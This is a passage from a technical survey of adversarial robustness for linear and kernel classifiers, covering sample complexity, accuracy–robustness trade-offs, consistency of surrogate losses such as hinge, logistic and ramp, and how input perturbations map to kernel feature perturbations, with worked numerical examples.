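- 0.017 for the chance of an unlucky sample.

The attack term makes up about a tenth of the total of 0.110. With a hundred times as many features and the same input length and radius, the attack term alone would rise to 0.114. With an l1 limit of 1 on the weights, the attack term would be 0.0004 for any number of features.

The ordinary term does not contain d explicitly, but it depends on the length of the inputs. If the typical size of a feature stays fixed as features are added, that length also grows like √d, and the attack term stays a constant fraction of the ordinary one. The attack worsens the dependence on dimension only when ε is large compared with the typical size of a feature, or becomes so as d grows.

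The drawback of an l1 limit is that it permits far fewer classifiers than an l2 limit of the same size. If the best classifier spreads its weight evenly over 784 features, its l1 norm is 28 times its l2 norm, so the l1 limit would have to be 28 times the l2 limit to include it. The advantage in the attack term then disappears. Tsilivis and colleagues likewise expected l2 solutions to do better when the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse.

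Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST with linear classifiers for all ten digits. In the first experiment, they trained on 1,000 random images, repeated this ten times for each setting, and found that a stronger l1 penalty narrowed the gap between robust training and test error. A narrower gap does not guarantee a lower test error, since a classifier with all weights at zero also has no gap.

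In the second experiment, they changed the number of pixels from 784 to 196 or 3,136 while keeping every image's l2 length the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value but left ε unchanged, so the attack became twice as strong relative to the pixel values. If they had also halved ε, the enlarged problem would have been equivalent to the original, because a classifier can give each of the four pixels half the original weight. The experiment therefore shows the effect of ε relative to the pixel values rather than a separate effect of dimension.

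Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Cullina and colleagues that another measure of complexity, the VC dimension, is no higher for linear classifiers under attack. The VC dimension is the largest number of points the classifiers can label in every possible way, and it depends on the number of parameters but not on the size of the weights.

### Why robust learning can need many more examples

Complexity bounds hold for every distribution, so they may overstate the data a particular problem needs. Schmidt and colleagues instead analyse one simple distribution. Each label y is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. The mean θ has l2 length √d, where d is the number of features, so a typical feature has a signal of about 1. The noise level σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

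They prove three results, in which the constants do not depend on d:

- A single example is enough for ordinary learning. The classifier w = yx has an error of at most 1% with high probability.
- For an l-infinity radius ε between d^(-1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging y_i x_i over a constant times ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1% with high probability.
- If σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4) and the coordinates of θ are themselves random draws from a standard normal distribution, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. This includes algorithms that produce non-linear classifiers.

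The gap can be seen in the averaging classifier, whose weights are θ plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√N in each coordinate. The noise mostly cancels across coordinates when the classifier scores a new input, so the average margin stays near d. But the attack reduces the margin by ε times the l1 norm of the weights, where the noise adds up because every coordinate contributes its absolute value. When noise dominates the weights, this reduction is about 0.8εdσ/√N, so the average robust margin is positive only if N exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². This threshold is proportional to ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

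The table gives the errors of the averaging classifier with a million features, a signal of +1 or -1 in each, σ = 15 and ε = 0.25.

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | Almost 0 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 33% |
| 12 | Almost 0 | 4.5% |
| 15 | Almost 0 | 0.04% |

A linear classifier using the exact θ would keep three quarters of its average margin under this attack and make almost no errors. Linear classifiers trained on few examples therefore fail because they don't learn θ accurately enough.

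The proof of the impossibility result uses a perturbation that defeats every algorithm. After N examples, the best estimate of θ is a shrunken version of their average. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value. With few examples, every coordinate is small enough, so the attack succeeds.

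The factor of log d between the upper and lower bounds matters in practice. With a million features and σ = 15, the impossibility result does not rule out learning from one example, so another method might do better than averaging. With 100 million features, σ = 50 and ε = 0.25, it implies that any algorithm given four examples has a robust error of at least 48%, whereas averaging needs over 100 examples.

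Schmidt and colleagues also describe a problem where robustness is hard because the classifier is linear. Every feature is +1 or -1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, but linear classifiers need more examples as d grows to resist even small l-infinity attacks. Rounding each perturbed feature to the nearer of +1 and -1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this helps explain why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

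### The trade-off between ordinary and robust error

More data cannot always remove the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) cites earlier examples in which no classifier achieves both the best ordinary error and the best robust error, even with unlimited data. In other examples it cites, one classifier achieves both with unlimited data, but a trade-off still appears with finite data.

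Gaussian classes with means θ and -θ and equal noise σ in every direction show when the conflict is unavoidable. The margin of a new example is Gaussian, with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ||w||_2. Subtracting the effect of the attack gives a robust error of

Φ(-(w·θ - ε||w||_*) / (σ||w||_2)).

Under an l2 attack, the dual norm cancels with the denominator, so the attack subtracts the constant ε/σ whatever the direction of w. There is then no trade-off between standard and robust error, because the direction w = θ minimises both.

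Under an l-infinity attack, the best direction depends on ε. Each weight is proportional to the amount by which its feature's signal exceeds ε, and is zero if the signal does not exceed ε. This is the earlier rule for a single example, with the class mean in place of the input. If some feature has a signal above ε, robust training with radius ε and unlimited data gives this direction for both the hinge and the logistic loss. This is because, among weight vectors of a given l2 length, both losses are lowest when w·θ - ε||w||_1 is largest.

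The next table uses one feature with a signal of 1, a hundred features with a signal of 0.1 each, and σ = 1. The attack at test time has a radius of 0.1.

| Training radius | Weight of the strong feature | Weight of each weak feature | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 15.9% | 18.4% |

Training with a radius equal to the attack's minimises the robust error but doubles the ordinary error. Training with half that radius achieves over 60% of the reduction in robust error and raises the ordinary error by only one percentage point. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) characterises the best linear classifiers against l2 and l-infinity attacks when the class means are known, and compares them with the classifier that has the lowest ordinary error.

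### Exact predictions when examples and features grow together

With limited data, the learned weights also contain noise, and the best training radius changes. Several papers calculate the errors exactly in the limit where N and d grow with N/d fixed. For Gaussian classes, the robust error depends on w only through w·θ, the dual norm of w and the standard deviation of the score. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces the training problem over d weights to an optimisation over a few numbers that determine these quantities.

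Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find a critical value of N/d. Below it, the data are robustly separable with high probability, and above it they are not. The critical value depends on the class means, the covariance matrix, the radius and the attack norm. The training radius has different effects on ordinary accuracy on the two sides:

- On robustly separable data, training against an l2 attack leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, while training against an l1 or l-infinity attack reduces it.
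- On data that are not robustly separable, training against an l2 attack improves ordinary accuracy. Training against an l-infinity attack improves it up to a certain radius and reduces it beyond that.

The l2 result for separable data agrees with the earlier finding that the robust and ordinary hard-margin SVMs have the same boundary. Increasing the radius can move a data set from the first case to the second. This explains why, in one of the paper's plots, ordinary accuracy under l-infinity training falls, rises, then falls again as the radius grows.

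A short argument helps to explain the effect of a large radius. Let θ̂ be the average of y_i x_i over a balanced training set. For either loss, convexity means that the average loss is at least the loss at the average robust margin, w·θ̂ - ε||w||_*. Setting w and b to zero gives every example a robust margin of zero, so the best classifier cannot have a negative average robust margin. It must satisfy

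w·θ̂ ≥ ε||w||_*.

Under an l2 attack, the cosine of the angle between a nonzero w and θ̂ is therefore at least ε/||θ̂||_2. As ε approaches the threshold at which w becomes zero, both robust methods approach the averaging classifier. If the classes are Gaussian with equal noise in every direction, and all directions of θ are equally plausible in advance, averaging is the best way to estimate the direction of θ. The best l2 training radius in this model is thus close to the threshold, whatever the attack radius at test time. With ||θ||_2 = 1, σ = 1 and two examples per feature, averaging has an ordinary error of 20.7%, compared with 15.9% for a classifier that uses the true θ.

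Under an l-infinity attack, the same inequality forces the weights to concentrate on the features with the largest averages as the radius ε approaches its threshold. Training then discards useful features, so a very large radius lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

These limits also restrict how much the choice of loss can matter. On robustly separable data, gradient descent on the unpenalised robust logistic loss finds the direction of the hard-margin robust SVM. Near the l2 threshold, both losses lead to averaging. The directions of the two classifiers can differ noticeably only at radii in between. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi warn that a linear loss, which some earlier analyses used for convenience, can behave very differently from the non-linear losses used in practice.

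In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) obtain formulas for the same kind of limit with a squared l2 penalty. For l-infinity attacks, they divide the radius by √d, because a mean of length 1 spread over d features gives each feature a signal of about 1/√d. Their illustrations use the robust hinge loss with a very small penalty. Simulations with 200 features, averaged over 20 runs, closely match the formulas.

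Both ordinary and robust error fall as N/d grows, especially steeply just after the data stop being robustly separable. By contrast, earlier work on linear regression with the squared loss and l2 attacks found double descent, in which the error rises and then falls again as data are added.

Taheri and colleagues also prove that for an l2 attack and class means of length 1, training with any radius from 0 to 1 achieves the lowest possible robust error as N/d tends to infinity. Ordinary training, which has radius 0, is therefore optimal against the attack in this limit, as the robust error formula for equal noise in every direction suggests. The choice of radius within this range affects robust error in that model only because data are limited.

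The exact analyses give less guidance on the penalty norm. Under an l2 attack with equal noise in every direction, a strong squared l2 penalty also turns w towards θ̂, so it can replace a large training radius. Under an l-infinity attack, the complexity bounds favour an l1 penalty, but the best choice depends on whether the signal is concentrated in a few features. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) studies regularisation in the high-dimensional limit. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) studies the trade-offs between the two kinds of error.

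*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calculates how much robust training protects against perturbations that fool the classifier without changing the true label. *Homogenization of l2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives exactly how l2 robust training progresses under stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step.

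Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what the best achievable trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is at a given N/d, and whether any form of robust training attains it for every attack radius.

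## Whether minimising a robust hinge or logistic loss minimises robust error

Robust training minimises a loss, usually to lower the robust error. Minimising robust error directly is difficult because it is a count of errors. Most small changes to the weights leave the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods cannot use it. Even without an attack, finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-hard, as Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) note in *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*.

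Training minimises a surrogate loss in place of the error because the surrogate is easier to minimise. The robust hinge and logistic losses are natural candidates because they bound the robust error from above, once the logistic loss is divided by log 2. Let r be the robust margin of an example, which counts as a robust error when r ≤ 0. The robust hinge loss, max(0, 1 - r), is never negative and is at least 1 when r ≤ 0. The robust logistic loss equals log 2 at r = 0 and grows as r falls, so dividing it by log 2 gives a loss with the same two properties. For the three examples with margins 3, 1 and -0.5, with ||w||_* = 1 and ε = 0.5, the robust error is 33%, the average hinge loss is 0.83 and the average scaled logistic loss is 0.90.

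If the bound is close to zero, so is the robust error. Otherwise, the classifier with the lowest bound need not have the lowest robust error. In the earlier data set of twenty examples at 1 and -1, two of them mislabelled, the robust SVM sets w to zero at ε = 0.9, although a boundary at zero has a robust error of only 10%. A classifier with w = 10 has that boundary, but its average robust hinge loss is 2, compared with 1 at w = 0.

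### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, driving its expected value to its minimum also drives the expected error to its minimum. This property concerns unlimited data, unlike the finite-sample bounds of the previous section. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, where the label is positive with some probability p.

Suppose p = 0.8. The expected hinge loss at score s is 0.8 max(0, 1 - s) + 0.2 max(0, 1 + s), which is 1.6 at s = -1, 1 at s = 0, 0.4 at s = 1 and 0.6 at s = 2. It is lowest at s = 1, and the expected logistic loss is lowest at s = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Both scores are positive, so minimising either loss predicts the more likely label.

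This works for every p other than one half, where both labels are equally good. A convex loss is calibrated for ordinary error exactly when it has a negative slope at zero and no corner there. The hinge loss has a slope of -1 at zero and the logistic loss a slope of -1/2, so both are calibrated. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, explain that for ordinary error calibration also guarantees consistency if the classifier may be any measurable function, which means practically any function. Training can then choose the best score at each input separately.

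An attack prevents this separation because the worst-case loss at one input depends on the scores at all inputs within ε of it, and neighbouring inputs may need different scores.

### Why evenly split labels cause the failure

If p = 0.5, the ordinary error is 50% whatever the score, but the robust error depends on the score. For a linear classifier with ||w||_* = 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can give an input with a score between -0.5 and 0.5 either label. The attacker can therefore make the prediction wrong whichever label is true, and the robust error is 100%. If the score is further from zero, the attacker cannot change the prediction, and the robust error is 50%.

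The table gives the expected losses at such an input. The last column applies the ramp loss, the hinge loss capped at 1, to the robust margin.

| Score | Robust error | Robust hinge loss | Robust logistic loss | Robust ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.75 | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The robust logistic loss is lowest at exactly the worst score, and the robust hinge loss does not distinguish 0 from 1. No other convex loss L can do better, because convexity means that

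(L(s) + L(-s)) / 2 ≥ L(0) for every s.

A score of zero therefore always minimises the expected loss when the labels are evenly split.

Meunier and colleagues use this property to show that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapt their argument into a short counterexample. Both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius R, and the attack radius is 2R, so an attacker can move any input to any other. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible.

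A classifier can have a score of 1/n at the centre of the ball and -1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves negative examples to the centre and positive examples away from it, so the robust error is 100% for every n. Yet the worst-case hinge loss is 1 + 1/n, which approaches its minimum of 1 as n grows. The same happens with any other convex loss that never increases with the margin.

The counterexample rules out a guarantee that covers every distribution. By itself, it does not show that convex losses do badly on realistic data, because no classifier is useful on the distribution it uses.

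### Linear classifiers

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, study linear classifiers without an intercept under l2 attacks. The inputs have length at most 1 and the weights have length exactly 1, so a robust error is a margin of at most ε. They prove that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for robust error in this setting. The result covers the robust hinge and logistic losses because, with the weight norm fixed, they are the ordinary losses shifted by ε. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that convex losses also fail under a weaker definition of calibration, for linear models, neural networks and all measurable functions.

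The published version of Bao and colleagues' paper also claimed that calibration guarantees consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) refuted this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for linear classifiers with weights of length 1. Their proof labels inputs with a linear rule, then flips the labels with a probability that varies across the input space. The rule still has the lowest robust error, but the noise shifts the minimum of the surrogate loss to weights with a different direction.

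One of their simulations shows how this happens. The inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle, and ε is 0.71. Labels are positive in the right half and negative in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter, they are negative with probability 75%.

1. Only inputs within 45° of w or -w have a score beyond ±0.71, so the attack makes at least half of all predictions wrong. The direction 45° attains this minimum of 50%, because the two arcs that it protects are the upper right and lower left quarters, which have no label noise.
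2. No margin exceeds 1, so the hinge loss is linear over the whole range and its minimum lies in the direction of the average of yx. This direction is 8.1°. Making the loss robust only adds 0.71 to the loss of every example, which leaves the direction unchanged.
3. At 8.1°, the protected arc on the left extends into the noisy quarter, and the robust error is 52.6%. In the simulation, the logistic loss and two non-convex losses also chose directions between 7° and 8.2°.

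Part of this failure comes from the restriction to linear classifiers. Without an attack, the hinge direction of 8.1° has an ordinary error of 9.6%, compared with 6.3% for the best direction, 0°. The fixed length of w also matters, because both robust methods would otherwise set w to zero here. This is because the average of yx has a length of only 0.56, less than the attack radius.

In a second simulation, the hinge and logistic losses fail only because w has a fixed length. The positive examples lie on a vertical line segment just to the right of the origin and the negative ones on another just to the left, each 0.109 from the vertical axis. With ε = 0.1, the direction (1, 0) has zero robust error. Minimising either loss gave directions close to vertical, with a robust error of 7% to 8%, because the classes differ much more in height than in horizontal position. A robust SVM with a free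 norm and no penalty would avoid this, since it can reach zero robust hinge loss, for example with w = (112, 0), and any classifier with zero robust hinge loss has zero robust error.

The twenty-example data set shows another effect of linearity. A non-linear rule that scores every positive input 1 and every negative input -1 has an average robust hinge loss of 0.2 at ε = 0.9 and the lowest possible robust error. The attacker cannot change its scores, because they are constant across each perturbation interval. A linear score must vary across the interval, so the attacker can increase the loss of an example that is already misclassified.

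### Non-convex losses

Meunier and colleagues and Frank and Niles-Weed looked for losses that penalise scores near zero. Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for consistency over all measurable classifiers. For a continuous, non-negative loss that never increases with the margin and tends to zero as it grows, the worst-case version is consistent if and only if

(L(s) + L(-s)) / 2 < L(0) for some s.

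The ramp loss meets the condition because its value at zero is 1, while its average over both labels is 0.5 at any score beyond ±1. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)), fails because its average at s and -s is always 0.5, the same as its value at zero. Shifting it to 1/(1 + exp(m - τ)), with τ above zero, makes it meet the condition. At τ = 1, for example, the loss at zero is 0.73, while the average at s = 3 and s = -3 is 0.55. Meunier and colleagues had conjectured that shifted losses like this are consistent, and the theorem confirms it for the shifted sigmoid.

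For the ramp loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also show that the robust error exceeds its minimum by at most a linear function of the amount by which the worst-case loss exceeds its own minimum. They left such bounds for other losses as an open problem, which *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies.

On the twenty-example data set, the ramp loss avoids the robust SVM's problem. The average robust ramp loss is 0.1 at w = 10, equal to the robust error, and 1 at w = 0. Each of the two mislabelled examples has a loss of at most 1, however negative its margin.

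For linear classifiers, however, the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues rules out a general guarantee for the ramp loss too. They prove consistency for some calibrated losses when the best classifier in the chosen class has zero robust error and some classifier in the class attains the lowest surrogate loss that any function can. In the simulation with two line segments, both conditions hold for a ramp that reaches zero just beyond a margin of ε, and it found the perfect direction. An ordinary ramp loss met only the zero-error condition and did no better than the hinge loss.

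Bao and colleagues compared four losses on nine handwritten-digit tasks, each separating 0 from one other digit, with an attack radius of 0.1 and 50 trials per task. Averaged over the tasks, the robust error was 10% for a shifted ramp loss, 11% for the hinge loss, 13% for a shifted sigmoid loss and 29% for the logistic loss. They conclude that the non-convex losses, especially the ramp loss, do better.

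The results give little support to calibration as the explanation. Under the corrected theorem, this ramp loss is calibrated at ε = 0.1 only if the shift is between 0.9 and 1.1, but the experiment used 0.5. The sigmoid loss was calibrated, yet the hinge loss beat it on seven of the nine tasks.

### Distributions on which convex losses work

The argument against convex losses relies on inputs whose labels are almost evenly split, so limiting label noise can restore calibration. Bao and colleagues assume that, for some ξ > 0, the more likely label has probability at least (1 + ξ)/2 at every input. In their setting, the hinge loss is then calibrated for robust error however small ξ is, because its expected value keeps falling as the score moves towards the more likely label, up to a score of 1.

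The logistic loss requires a more certain label. The score that minimises it is log(p/(1 - p)). This must exceed ε, so ξ must exceed tanh(ε/2). At ε = 0.5, the more likely label must have a probability above 62%. Minimising the robust logistic loss moves the score slightly further from zero, which lowers the threshold to about 59%.

Calibration is still weaker than consistency for linear classifiers. In the circle simulation, the more likely label has a probability of at least 75% at every input, yet minimising the hinge loss still gives the wrong direction.

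Frank's later work, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), shows that, under some assumptions about the distribution, a convex loss is consistent over all measurable classifiers exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, in a suitable sense. The ball counterexample shows why uniqueness matters. Always predicting positive and always predicting negative are equally good there, but a classifier that mixes them has the highest robust error possible. Scores close to zero let training approach such a mixture with almost no increase in surrogate loss. When only one classifier is best, the evenly split cases no longer allow a harmful mixture.

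### The computational cost of robust linear classification

A linear classifier is also called a halfspace, because it assigns all inputs on one side of a hyperplane to the same class. How hard it is to find a robust halfspace depends mainly on the label noise.

If some halfspace labels every example correctly under every perturbation in a norm ball, the linear and second-order cone programmes described earlier find such a halfspace in polynomial time. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) characterises the more general perturbation sets for which efficient learning is possible in this noiseless case.

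They also give an efficient algorithm for any l_p attack when each label flips at random with the same probability, q, below one half. A convex loss can handle noise of this kind if q is known. Suppose that some w with ||w||_* ≤ 1 gives every example a margin of at least a before the flips, where a is slightly larger than ε. Take the loss

(1 - q)(1 - m/a) for m ≤ a, and q(1 - m/a) for m > a.

With q = 0.2, the expected loss over the random flip is 0.32 at every unflipped margin of at least a, 0.56 at a/2, 0.8 at zero and 1.28 at -a. Therefore, among weights with ||w||_* ≤ 1, only classifiers that are robust on every unflipped example attain the minimum. This does not contradict the results of Bao and colleagues, because the loss is designed for a single noise rate and no input has evenly split labels.

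The problem is much harder when the noise has no such structure. Minimising robust error is NP-hard in general, because the case ε = 0 is minimising ordinary error, which is already NP-hard. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) allows arbitrary label noise and requires the output to be a halfspace. It gives a learning algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result, and shows that the problem is computationally harder under l-infinity attacks than under l_p attacks with 2 ≤ p < ∞.

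Xue and colleagues tried minimising the number of training errors directly. Their algorithm changes one weight at a time on random subsets of the data, and the final classifier takes a majority vote over 100 runs. On two classes of CIFAR10 images, the algorithm took 1.74 hours, compared with about 11 seconds for a linear SVM. Both classifiers were about 82% accurate on unmodified images. An attack with ε = 0.0625 reduced the accuracy of the voting classifier to 34% and that of the SVM to zero. On MNIST, under an attack with ε = 0.3, the SVM was more accurate, at 34% compared with 26% for the voting classifier.

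These figures may overstate the robustness of the voting classifier. The attacker trained a neural network to imitate each classifier and used the network's gradients, so an attack may have failed only because the imitation was poor. Xue and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the lack of a margin. Many boundaries have zero training error on such easily separated classes, and the search stops at the first one it finds, even if that boundary passes very close to one class. Training on perturbed images made their method more robust.

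Convex losses remain in use largely because training can reliably find their minimum. The ramp loss is flat for every example with a negative robust margin, so a gradient method gets zero gradient from the examples that most need correcting and can stop at a poor local minimum. For linear classifiers, the ramp loss also lacks a general consistency guarantee that would justify the harder optimisation. A convex loss gives an upper bound on the robust error, which is useful when the loss is small.

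### Lower bounds that hold for every classifier

A high robust loss after training may come from the data or from the choice of classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier could achieve on a given data set. It extends earlier work on the robust error to a wide range of convex losses, including the cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss.

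For two classes and an individual budget, the bound has a simple form. Give each training example i a number ψ_i between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label throughout the perturbation ball. If the balls of a positive and a negative example overlap, an attacker can move both to the same point, where the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The lower bound is therefore the solution of

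minimise -(1/N) Σ_i log ψ_i subject to ψ_i + ψ_j ≤ 1 whenever examples i and j have different labels and overlapping balls.

This is a convex problem, however complicated the classifiers it covers.

Suppose a dataset has a single feature, with a positive example at 0 and negative examples at -1 and 1. At ε = 0.6, the positive example's interval overlaps both of the others. The best choice is ψ = 1/3 for the positive example and 2/3 for each negative one, which gives an average loss of 0.64. Robust logistic regression reaches this value by setting w to zero and predicting a probability of 1/3 for the positive class everywhere, so no neural network could have a lower worst-case logistic loss on these data. Always predicting negative attains the corresponding lower bound of 1/3 on the robust error.

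At ε = 0.4, the intervals no longer overlap and the lower bound falls to zero. Robust logistic regression still has a loss of 0.64, all of which now comes from using a linear classifier, because no linear rule can separate a positive example from negative ones on both sides.

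## Perturbations that pass through a kernel or a neural network

The last data set, with a positive example at 0 and negative ones at -1 and 1, becomes linearly separable when x² is added as a second feature. With features Φ(x) = (x, x²), w = (0, -1) and b = 0.25, the score is 0.25 - x², which is positive only for x between -0.5 and 0.5. This classifier labels all three examples correctly under every perturbation smaller than 0.5, and scaling up w and b makes its robust logistic loss arbitrarily small.

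The classifier is linear in Φ(x), but the attacker changes x, so the loss of margin depends on the input. At ε = 0.4, the worst perturbation raises x² by 0.16 for the example at 0 and lowers it by 0.64 for the example at 1. The loss of margin is therefore no longer ε||w||_* for every example.

### Perturbations of the features

A kernel is a function k(x, x') = Φ(x)·Φ(x') that measures how similar two inputs are. The weight vector of a kernel SVM is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors Φ(x_i), so the classifier can compute every score from kernel values alone, even when Φ has infinitely many coordinates. The norm ||.||_H is Euclidean length in the feature space and, like the l2 norm, is its own dual.

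If an attacker could add any vector d with ||d||_H ≤ r to the features, the linear theory would apply unchanged, and the margin would fall by exactly r||w||_H for both the hinge and logistic losses. Xu and colleagues extend their equivalence between a shared budget and a norm penalty to this setting, provided no hyperplane separates the classes in the feature space.

That condition fails for the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x') = exp(-γ||x - x'||_2²), which can separate any set of distinct training inputs. Xu and colleagues point out that the norm penalty is then only an upper bound. This exception rarely changes the trained classifier. If N training inputs lie far apart, their features are nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the largest geometric margin in the feature space is about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. By the earlier result for separable data, any shared budget above this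 margin gives the same solutions as the norm penalty.

### From an input radius to a feature radius

Real attackers change inputs, so the useful question is how far an input perturbation moves the features. The squared distance is

||Φ(x + δ) - Φ(x)||_H² = k(x + δ, x + δ) + k(x, x) - 2k(x, x + δ).

For the Gaussian kernel, the first two terms equal 1, so an l2 perturbation of size ε moves the features by exactly

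r = √(2 - 2exp(-γε²)).

The table uses γ = 1.

| Input radius ε | Feature radius r | Linear approximation, ε√(2γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 1.124 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 1.401 | 2.828 |

However far the input moves, r stays below √2, or about 1.414.

Every input within ε of x has features within r of Φ(x). The worst-case loss over the input ball is therefore at most L(m - r||w||_H), and a classifier that withstands all feature perturbations of size r also withstands all input perturbations of size ε. Xu and colleagues prove this for any kernel whose feature distance shrinks to zero with the input distance, which includes every continuous kernel on a bounded region.

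A kernel classifier can be robust to input perturbations even when the feature bound cannot guarantee it. Suppose w = Φ(x₀) and b = 0 for some input x₀. The score at x is then exp(-γ||x - x₀||_2²), which is positive everywhere, so no input perturbation can change the prediction. But the margin at x₀ and the norm of w are both 1, so the feature bound guarantees nothing once the feature perturbation radius r reaches 1. With γ = 1, this happens at ε = 0.83. The bound is loose because the features of inputs form a curved surface, and most feature perturbations lead to points that no input can produce.

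The same limit applies to every Gaussian kernel machine without an intercept. All features have length 1, so no margin can exceed ||w||_H, and so the bound can't certify any input when ε ≥ 0.83.

### A refuted theorem

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed that for kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs, and decrease with it, the two kinds of robustness match exactly. If k(x, x') = f(||x - x'||) with f decreasing, the theorem stated that for every w, x and c > 0

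max over ||δ|| ≤ c of w·Φ(x - δ) = max over ||d||_H ≤ √(2f(0) - 2f(c)) of w·(Φ(x) + d).

In *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) refuted a claim in that paper with a counterexample that uses the Gaussian kernel and w = Φ(x).

1. The left-hand side is the largest value of k(x, x - δ). A Gaussian kernel is largest when its two inputs are identical, so the maximum is 1, at δ = 0.
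2. On the right-hand side, d can point in the direction of w, which has length 1. The maximum is therefore 1 + √(2 - 2f(c)), which exceeds 1 for every positive c.

With γ = 1 and c = 1, the two sides are 1 and 2.12. If an attacker instead tries to lower the score, an input perturbation can reduce it from 1 to 0.37, while a feature perturbation of the matching size could reduce it to -0.12 and change the prediction.

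The proof wrongly assumes that the features of real inputs can come arbitrarily close to any point in the feature space. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi note that these features all lie within a ball of radius √f(0). Only weighted sums of them can approach every point. The left-hand side still never exceeds the right-hand side, and robustness guarantees require only this inequality. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi add that Xu and colleagues do not use the theorem elsewhere, so the equivalence with a norm penalty and the consistency proof remain valid.

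### A kernel that defeats the norm penalty

Xu and colleagues use a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise to show how an SVM can fail on new data. An SVM with this kernel is also vulnerable to attack, because any change to an input, however small, moves its features by √2. Suppose that distinct training examples each have a margin of 1 with b = 0. The score is then ±1 at the training inputs and zero everywhere else, so an arbitrarily small perturbation can remove the whole margin. A norm penalty can shrink the scores at the training inputs, but the scores at neighbouring inputs remain zero.

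A Gaussian kernel with a very large γ behaves almost as badly. With γ = 10,000, an input change of 0.02 moves the features by 1.40. A classifier is robust to input changes only if the kernel keeps the resulting feature change small and the norm penalty keeps the effect of that change on the score small.

### Adversarial training with kernels

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, train a kernel SVM against feature perturbations. They set the feature radius r to √(2f(0) - 2f(ε)) and put r||w||_H inside the hinge, which gives the robust linear SVM in the kernel's feature space. Each training step uses one random training example and one random feature to approximate the kernel, which avoids computing the full kernel matrix. They cite the refuted theorem only as an inequality, so its failure does not affect their method.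 The method minimises an upper bound on the loss from input attacks.

In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to regression with the squared loss. The worst-case loss is (|y - f(x)| + r||f||_H)², which is the earlier formula for linear regression with ||f||_H in place of ||w||_*. They minimise it by repeatedly solving a weighted kernel ridge regression (least squares with a squared norm penalty) and updating the weights after each round.

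With a fixed kernel, training against input perturbations remains convex. For any fixed perturbed input, the score is linear in w, so the worst-case loss is a maximum of convex functions. However, this loss no longer has the closed form it has for a linear model, because finding the worst input is generally intractable.

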